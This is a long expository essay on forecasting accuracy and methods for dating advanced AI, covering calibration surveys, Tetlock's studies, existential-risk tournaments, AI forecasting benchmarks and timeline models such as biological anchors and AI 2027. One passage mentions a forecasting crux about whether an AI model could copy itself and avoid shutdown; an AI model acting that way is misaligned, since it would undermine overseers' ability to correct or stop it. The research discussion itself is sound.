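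The other source of evidence is LessWrong's surveys of its own members. In one survey, respondents answered ten factual questions and gave a probability that each answer was right. As a group they were overconfident, though probably less so than the subjects of published experiments. Members with closer ties to the site did better, including CFAR alumni and people whose posts had earned many votes. The most highly rated members overestimated their scores by only about 0.14 questions out of ten, and most of that came from a single question about a video game.

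The survey can't show that taking part in LessWrong improves calibration, because it had no control group and did not test the same people before and after they joined. Members with high scores on standardised tests were less overconfident, and people who are already careful with probabilities may be more likely to join the site, write popular posts and pay for a workshop. Comparing the results with published experiments is also unreliable, since people look overconfident on hard or misleading questions and underconfident on easy ones. For example, if the obvious first guess on a question about a famous racehorse is correct, a thousand people who make that guess with little confidence will all seem underconfident. Fixing this requires more questions rather than more people.

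The community's calibration is also hard to track over time. *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025), written by the organiser of the members' survey, describes the calibration question as one that changes every year. A better or worse result from one year to the next could therefore come from the question rather than the people. A trial would settle much of this within a year if it randomly assigned half of a large group of newcomers to get the training, then gave them all the same varied set of questions.

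## Does skill on near-term questions carry over to distant ones?

The Good Judgment Project tested its training on questions that mostly closed within months. Rationalists want to use the same skills on questions about AI that may stay open until 2050 or 2100. If the skills help less with distant questions, training in base rates could improve someone's forecasts of next spring's elections without improving her forecasts about advanced AI.

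For the skill to carry over, the distant future has to be partly predictable, since nobody can be good at forecasting a coin toss. The people who do well on short-term questions also have to do well on long-term ones, and some forecasters have doubts about this. Sempere (2023) wrote in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

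The Good Judgment Project's records give some indication of how fast accuracy fades. Luke Muehlhauser, by then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reproduced an unpublished chart from the project in his review *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019). About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary volunteers were no better than chance at predicting the outcome. Superforecasters were much better than chance at that distance, and roughly as accurate as they were 125 days before the close. Muehlhauser thought this was at least compatible with a slow decline over longer periods. But the chart stops at about a year, and a forecast for 2060 covers a period more than thirty times as long.

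### Scoring old predictions

Muehlhauser looked for large sets of old forecasts made at least ten years ahead to see how they had turned out, but found that he could learn little from them. Many were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted reliable weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, but didn't specify how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Others were precise, such as a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, but the forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration.

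Muehlhauser also found few studies that compared forecasts with a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend. Without a baseline, a forecaster can build a good record by predicting things that everybody expects. The forecasters also had little reason to be careful. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them. He paid for a new scoring study, hoping to avoid these problems, but advised readers not to draw major conclusions from that one either.

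Two writers who tried anyway in 2022 came to opposite conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, discussed the predictions of three science fiction writers on his blog, Cold Takes. Most looked at least 30 years ahead, and often more than 50. Isaac Asimov got about half of his right, including some that were far from obvious at the time. Arthur C. Clarke had a similar hit rate with less impressive hits, and Robert Heinlein managed about 35%. Karnofsky thought the record as a whole looked "fine". The programmer Dan Luu judged futurists' record to be "overall quite bad", in the words of Linch (2022), who summarized Luu's essay on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible, many of them also rationalists). Luu also counted that record as evidence against present-day attempts to predict the distant future.

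Part of the difference comes from whom they studied. Luu wanted to know which methods of prediction had worked, and he took his predictors from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing them himself. Karnofsky studied three novelists. He said their predictions involved much less care and work than current forecasts about AI, so he thought the comparison somewhat unfair to the AI forecasters. The rest of the difference probably comes from standards. Scorers have to decide what a loosely worded prediction meant. For example, it isn't clear whether a passing remark of Heinlein's about space travel meant travel for the masses. Scorers also have no agreed standard for a good hit rate. Getting half right would be brilliant if each prediction had seemed like a one-in-ten chance in 1964, but poor if each had seemed nearly certain. Nobody wrote those probabilities down, so one person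 can call a record fine while another calls much the same record bad.

Even if people agreed on how well the futurists did, we would learn little about training, because nobody also tested them on short-range questions. Their results could show whether anyone can predict fifty years ahead, but not whether a good record over six months helps to identify who can.

### Bombs and borders, 25 years on

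Philip Tetlock's earlier research is the usual source for the claim that long-range forecasting is hopeless. In the project behind his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists and non-specialists gave probabilities for political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead. Specialists struggled to beat people from other fields, and both groups had trouble beating simple extrapolation on subjects such as changes of leader. Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser checked the book's figures and found a smaller decline than that phrase had led him to expect. Only a few ten-year forecasts, and no 25-year ones, had come due by 2005, so the book provides almost no evidence about accuracy over such long periods.

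Tetlock put some longer-range questions to 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and by 2022 the deadlines had passed for all those that looked no more than 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Both groups had estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of 40 possible secessions and border changes over the same periods. Participants spent roughly a minute on each country and had to round every answer to the nearest tenth.

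Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it well. Their Brier scores averaged 0.034 across all three periods, compared with 0.057 for the other participants. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The specialists also did better than a rule that gave every country the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists had no advantage, averaging 0.097 compared with 0.092 for everyone else.

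In a follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), the same researchers measured how well forecasters distinguished the countries that changed from those that did not. Their measure is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case that happened than to one that didn't, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On nuclear proliferation, specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while non-specialists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The proliferation specialists gave Pakistan, North Korea and India average chances of between 71% and 75% of going nuclear within 25 years, and all three did. They also gave a 52% chance to Iran, which did not.

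The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that nuclear proliferation was much easier to forecast because it has more regular causes. A country needs certain materials, money and a government that wants the bomb, and a specialist can check for each of these. Borders change for too many different reasons to be checked this way. Advanced AI also needs identifiable inputs, such as chips and electricity, but AI forecasters have no past cases to learn from, while proliferation specialists had several.

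The study shows that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, which a few sceptics had declared impossible. It supports the rationalist case less strongly. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects that forecasters had a fair chance of predicting, and the samples were tiny, with only 15 proliferation specialists across both years. The specialists' advantage also came after years of work on the subject, whereas superforecasters and CFAR graduates are generalists. On this evidence, someone who wants to know about AI in 2050 might do better to ask people who have studied AI than people who are good at forecasting in general.

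One part of the result does favour training in probability. If an event has the same chance f of happening in each period, independently of the others, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 1% chance of nuclear war each year compounds to a 63% chance over a century. Someone who gives a country a 20% chance of getting nuclear weapons within five years should say 36% for ten years and 67% for 25. Most participants who gave a real chance at five years raised their estimates too little for longer periods. The proliferation specialists' forecasts came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate. A course could teach the formula in minutes, but the researchers could not tell whether following it had made anyone more accurate.

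Anyone who gives a catastrophe a low probability gains a little credit each year it doesn't happen, whether or not the probability was right. The participants' forecasts about nuclear war are an example. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the other participants put it at 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had, they would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against the others' 0.73. The specialists' better record also didn't help with the longest-range questions, because both groups gave almost the same chance of nuclear war within a century, 40% and 42%.

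### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most direct attempt to connect short-range forecasting skill with beliefs about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock now works, ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats to humanity. They answered questions about the next few years and about 2030, 2050 and 2100, so that researchers could later see whether the people who were right about the near future held particular views about the distant one.

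Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons. The institute offered money for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others. Distant questions have no outcomes to score yet, so it also paid people for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reported wide disagreement between experts and superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. They disagreed most about AI. Superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%, about eight times as much. Months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants.

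The format may explain some of this. Several participants wrote afterwards that everything took longer than they expected, that replies to their comments could take more than a week, and that they would rather have talked. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts also weren't a neutral sample. People who already worry about extinction are more likely to spend months discussing it, and 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

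The questions' wording may also have affected the numbers. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a million-fold. An institute staff member expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had settled views, but nobody had tested that. If phrasing can shift answers that much, the gap between 0.38% and 3% is hard to treat as a precise measurement.

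Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war too. We would have little reason to expect this if their views on AI came only from studying AI. Participants probably disagree partly because they differ in how fragile they think the world is in general.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's summary of the scores, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three standard language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

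| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' lead on AI did not extend to the other questions, and across all 38 questions the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters forecast 0.32, and the actual figure was 0.01. Experts may expect more from new technology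 than other people do, which would help their scores when the technology advances quickly and hurt them when it stalls.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Participants were still far more accurate than a comparison group of educated members of the public.

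The institute then checked whether participants' short-range accuracy correlated with their estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Superforecasters did not have a better record than others within the tournament, and on AI they had a worse one, which undercuts the argument that their record supports their low estimate of AI risk.

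Nobody knows yet who was right about 2100, so this result doesn't show that skill fails to carry over. The test is also weak because it has 38 questions, many of them on related subjects, so luck has a large effect on who looks accurate and could hide a modest link. The next large group of questions closes in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

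### Why the two sides did not converge

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more conversation. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists. The project lasted eight weeks and included video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31.

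The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. A catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The debate caused little of even this small change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

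Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. The institute asked participants to look for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find a model that could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

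Both groups expected powerful AI. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the worried group gave 88%. Sceptics put the chance of AI causing extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. They differed over timing, with the median worried participant expecting AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

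These dates reflected different ideas about what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be hard. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans spread across the continents. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems first. Judging people by their short-range forecasts tends to favour the sceptics' habits, because the world does change slowly over a few months and long arguments usually go wrong somewhere. But a short-range record can't show whether those habits also suit a technology with no precedent, which is what the two sides disagree about.

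The institute chose these people because they disagreed strongly, so other groups might have converged more. Still, the project gives little reason to hope that better forecasts about the next few years will soon settle the argument about AI risk.

### What AI forecasters add

Researchers can now also use AI systems to test how far forecasting skill extends. A single system can answer thousands of questions, so they can vary the type of question and see where its accuracy drops.

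The main test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and other public forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly higher than the superforecasters' median on the market questions. The test for a difference in overall accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, far above the 0.05 threshold below which researchers usually claim a difference. This does not show that there is no difference, and the institute said the results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

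Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026). The human forecasts all dated from July 2024, so the institute had to use a statistical adjustment to cover the two years since then. The superforecasters had also worked mostly alone and had little chance to revise their forecasts, although teamwork and revision are a large part of their method. Good Judgment also complained that some supposedly difficult market questions mainly tested the ability to look things up, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Finally, it suspected that models were copying the current market prices, which forecasters see for each market question. The forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

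The objection about old human forecasts is now much weaker, because the forecasting site Metaculus compares AI systems with people who are forecasting at the same time. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the humans had won by 20 points. The four best individual forecasters in the latest round were still human. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says that language models are now close to the best humans, a year after writing that they could not compete with them, though he also works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

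The point about copying is more serious, but it applies to humans too. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the ForecastBench data, Dominus (2026) points out that the superforecasters had also seen the market prices. Of 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by repeating the price. None did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to doing so. On the benchmark's index, always answering 50% scores 50 and copying the price scores about 71. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. The institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

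Much of the measured skill on those questions therefore comes from a crowd that has already worked on them. No crowd can give comparable help with a question about AI in 2060, because none has had the chance to learn from its mistakes on forecasts that far ahead. Tests of AI forecasters are also as short-range as tests of human ones. Metaculus lists two typical questions from its spring 2026 round: how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March.

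Forecasting skill doesn't always carry over even from one kind of short-range question to another. The Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. About a year later, the psychiatrist and rationalist blogger Scott Alexander discussed this with institute staff for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

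Causal questions are even harder, for both people and machines. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after the election. A Democratic victory would then predict economic trouble without causing it, and a correct answer to the conditional question would mislead anyone deciding how to vote. A government asking whether an AI law would reduce the risk faces the same difficulty. Nobody can rerun history to check a causal forecast, so the institute uses Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. This can show whether a system can distinguish causal questions from conditional ones, although the game is far simpler than a real country.

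AI progress seems especially hard to forecast. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. One of his examples is their summer 2026 forecast that AI had only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Forecasters also underestimated AI's progress at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) describes a February 2026 survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. The leading systems matched that benchmark within five months, although many of the superforecasters had said that beating it would not mean much.

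Some of the experts Alexander consulted did not think there was a problem. Good forecasters will sometimes be wrong, and forecasts about AI tend to fail together because one mistaken guess about the general pace of progress can make twenty predictions wrong. A bad year could therefore reflect a single error. This explains less well why forecasters would err in the same direction several years in a row. They could see each year that they had expected too little progress, and such feedback is supposed to make short-range questions easy to learn from.

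## How is a date for advanced AI estimated?

One way to estimate a date is to ask experts, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task. Such machines could presumably do any job, yet the median date for the full automation of all human occupations was 2116. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which cites the survey, adds that most experts don't seem to have thought much about the question.

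Forecasters who have thought about the question at length mostly use one of four methods. They count the years that researchers have tried and failed to build advanced AI, compare computers with brains, extend a trend in what AI systems can do, or simulate the progress of AI research. Each method calculates a timeline from a set of inputs. Other people can check the arithmetic, but the inputs are harder to check, and one or two of them usually determine the result.

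### Base rates

The simplest method uses only the length of time people have been trying to build advanced AI. It goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that at the start every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of another sunrise after N sunrises in a row as (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to her record, one with a sunrise and one without.

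For AI, each year without artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do almost any mental task as well as a person, counts as a failure. Researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 they had failed for 70 years in a row. Laplace's rule puts the chance of failing again in the next year at 71/72, in the year after that at 72/73, and so on. The product of the first ten fractions is 71/81, because the other terms cancel. That is an 88% chance of failing for another ten years, and a 12% chance of succeeding within them.

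In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) found severe problems with this calculation. A uniform prior implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Nobody who knew how ambitious research projects usually go would have believed that, and the early optimism still inflates the estimate for today. The results also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long each trial lasts. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%.

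Davidson's remedy was to choose the first year's chance by judgement. If that chance is 1 in (b + 1), then after n years of failure the chance of failing for m more years is

(b + n) / (b + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where b = 1. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, then b = 299, and after 70 years of failure the chance of ten more is 369/379. The chance of success within those ten years is therefore 2.6%, less than a quarter of what Laplace's rule gives for the same history.

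In this version, the 70 failures lower the chance for the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, whereas under Laplace's rule they lower it from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72. Davidson concluded that the lack of AGI so far is only weak evidence against getting it soon. Within this framework, anyone who puts the chance very low must have expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

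So the estimate depends almost entirely on the first year's chance, which Davidson took from reference classes. One was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 examples, which had taken a median of 75 years. Another was technology that transforms work and society. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate, but he called all the arguments for it fairly weak and thought reasonable people could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction.

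Besides counting each year as a trial, Davidson defined trials as percentage increases in the total work AI researchers had done, or in the computing power used for the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so the coming years would contain many more trials than one per year. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% if he counted years, 8% if he counted researchers' work and 15% if he counted computing power. Averaging over several versions gave him 8%, with 1% and 18% as low and high estimates. He presented these as reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances.

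A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer posted on LessWrong, argued that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at AGI, let alone to give it a probability. Davidson had a partial answer. He compared his framework with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the results agreed within a factor of two. Treating each year as an attempt therefore makes little difference to the results, but the probability given to the first attempt is still a judgement.

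The method also leaves out how close AI systems are to the goal. It gives the same answer whether the best system can write working software or can barely finish a sentence. Davidson left this evidence out on purpose because he wanted a starting figure that people could revise. He acknowledged that some forecasters consider it the most important evidence.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, had tried to use some of that evidence in a 2020 report. She asked how much computing power it would take to train a human-level AI, and when someone would be able to afford it.

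Nobody knew how much computation it would take, so she used biology as a guide. Her main estimates, or anchors, started from the computing power of the human brain and made different assumptions about how far ahead an AI would have to learn to plan (seconds, weeks or years). A much larger anchor was the computation done by all animal brains over the whole of evolution, which she estimated from nematode worms alone because other animals added a negligible amount. She gave each anchor a weight and combined them.

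To estimate when enough computing power would be available, Cotra projected how much companies would spend, how fast the price of computing would fall, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Multiplying these together gives the growth of "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently programs use it. The forecast date is when effective compute reaches the requirement. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Transformative AI here means AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution.

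Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written as a dialogue. It opens in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted human-level AI for about 2010 because supercomputers would by then match his estimate of the brain's power, 10 trillion operations a second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. A forecaster can plot the first on a graph, but the second is much harder to measure, and Yudkowsky wrote that "we know almost nothing" about the third.

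Yudkowsky illustrated this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, we couldn't date the end of the world without knowing today's minimum. Yudkowsky also expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find a better one first.

By 2026, most people who follow the subject thought a date around 2050 was too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander blamed Cotra's estimate that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. John Crox, reviewing a later version of her model with data from the research group Epoch AI, put the real figure at 10.7. By Alexander's account, effective compute had to grow about a trillionfold. That would take nearly 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year, but less than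 12 at 10.7-fold.

Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computing power needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She lowered this figure because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on the general abilities that a transformative system would need. Later research found that the measured speed of progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like the one in that study. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

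The retrospectives disagree about how much of Yudkowsky's criticism this supports. Alexander thinks the anchors held up well, because the extreme ones roughly cancel out and removing all but the most plausible hardly changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that estimating the required computing power was the hard part, that Cotra got it seriously wrong, and that Yudkowsky's criticism of the method still holds.

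The error in the growth rate is well established, because people have measured that rate. But nobody can know how much computing power AGI requires until somebody builds it, so it is too early to call the anchors right or wrong. Alexander notes that the corrected model gives a date of about 2030, "which matches the current vibes", but agreement with current opinion is a weak test.

The model's forecast was also overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely. Two years after the report appeared, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out one cause. Cotra had entered some of the most important rates as single numbers instead of ranges, so the final timeline did not reflect her uncertainty about them.

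### Extending a trend

Forecasters now have a more direct measure of progress than computing power. METR, the organisation that tests AI models, gives them software tasks and records how long each task takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds about half the time. If the horizon now is H₀ and it doubles every T months, then after t months it will be

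H = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

Cotra, who now works at METR, used this trend in January 2026 to forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would reach somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because progress seemed to have sped up recently, though nobody could be sure. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40, which is what three doublings in a year would give.

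Cotra gave up this forecast within two months. She explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. She no longer found it plausible that, after ten more months of such progress, AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

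Measurement had become a serious problem. The 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at the old pace. The test had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. Many of the human times for long tasks were also guesses. A forecaster who extends the line from this point could be off by a year because of measurement uncertainty alone.

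Long horizons are also hard to interpret. Cotra observed that almost nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging job between several people, whereas a year-long software project normally consists of smaller jobs. If an AI system could reliably do two weeks of work at a time, a team of such systems might manage projects of almost any length, and a horizon of a year would mean little. She doubted that this would fully work, because people on a large project need some grasp of the whole, but thought it might for a surprisingly large class of software. Horizons also depend on the type of task. She thought agents had already passed 100 hours on a few very precisely specified jobs, such as writing a program that translates code into a form a computer can run.

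The method's weakest assumption is therefore the link between the horizon and the event people want to date. If the trend holds, forecasters can use METR's line to estimate when an AI system will do month-long software tasks. It takes a separate judgement to say that such a system could replace a company's programmers, and a bolder one to say that it would amount to AGI.

Other trends need the same kind of judgement. The AI Futures Project estimated in late 2025 that revenue at the leading AI companies was around $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually. At that rate, it would pass $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gives this extrapolation some weight but admits there is something silly about it, because every earlier technology industry that grew so fast eventually levelled off.

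### Adding the speed-up from AI research

None of these calculations allows for AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, published a timelines model that included this effect. It accompanied *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the arrival of superhuman AI. Real events have so far run somewhat behind the story's schedule. The model estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply.

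The simpler of its two versions started from METR's trend but used the 80% time horizon, the length of task a model completes four times in five. In early 2025 that was about 15 minutes. Two of the forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland, each estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would have. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of human work, and Lifland chose ten years to allow for the difference between METR's tidy test problems and real jobs.

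They then had to choose between two growth curves. One had a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, shorter than the long-run average of about seven. The other was "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The table shows how long growth from 15 minutes takes on each curve, assuming a 2,000-hour working year and no help from AI.

| Doubling time | To 1.5 months of work | To 10 years of work |
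|---|---|---|
| 7 months, constant | 5.8 years | 9.5 years |
| 4.5 months, constant | 3.7 years | 6.1 years |
| 4.5 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |

The choice of threshold changes the estimated date by years if the doubling time is constant, but by about eight months if growth accelerates, because the later doublings then happen quickly.

The modellers then accounted for AI speeding up AI research. They treated the waiting time as an amount of work, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace. They estimated that AI was already making research on algorithms about 1.1 times as fast, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast, in Lifland's median estimate. Between those points, they assumed the multiplier grew by a constant percentage for each unit of progress, so halfway along it was the geometric mean of the two, about 3.1. They did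 not apply this speed-up to growth in computing power, so they averaged the multiplier with 1, which made overall progress at the halfway point about twice as fast as in 2024.

The program simulated the work one day at a time, adding each day's progress and raising the multiplier slightly, until the work was done. With these figures, five years of work at the 2024 pace takes about two years and seven months. The program repeated the calculation many times, drawing most of the inputs at random from ranges the forecasters had chosen, and the spread of results became the timeline.

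The forecasters preferred a more complicated version called "benchmarks and gaps". It started from the date when AI systems would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering. It then added time for further obstacles, such as working with large, complex codebases. They estimated the length of each of these gaps directly.

### A physicist's objections

The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, concentrated on the superexponential curve, to which the forecasters had given at least 40% of the probability. If every doubling takes 90% as long as the last, then infinitely many doublings take only a finite time:

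T₀ + 0.9T₀ + 0.81T₀ + … = T₀ / 0.1

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value and whatever threshold the forecaster has chosen. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026. The forecast fixed the 10% with little explanation, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

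Titotal also showed that the data gave little reason to prefer any particular curve. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's only 11 data points and saw almost no difference in how well they fit. By 2030, one curve had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible argument for giving some points more weight than others. They put a superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year to about ten years away, except for one curve that never reached that level.

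Some of the objections were to plain mistakes. When titotal ran the research speed-up backwards from 2025, it implied that AI progress was already about 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain from AI tools was between 3% and 30%. The benchmarks-and-gaps version included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but its simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had set themselves, and one forecaster's dates were quite different from the curve's. A graph that the group had shared as its prediction did not come from the model either.

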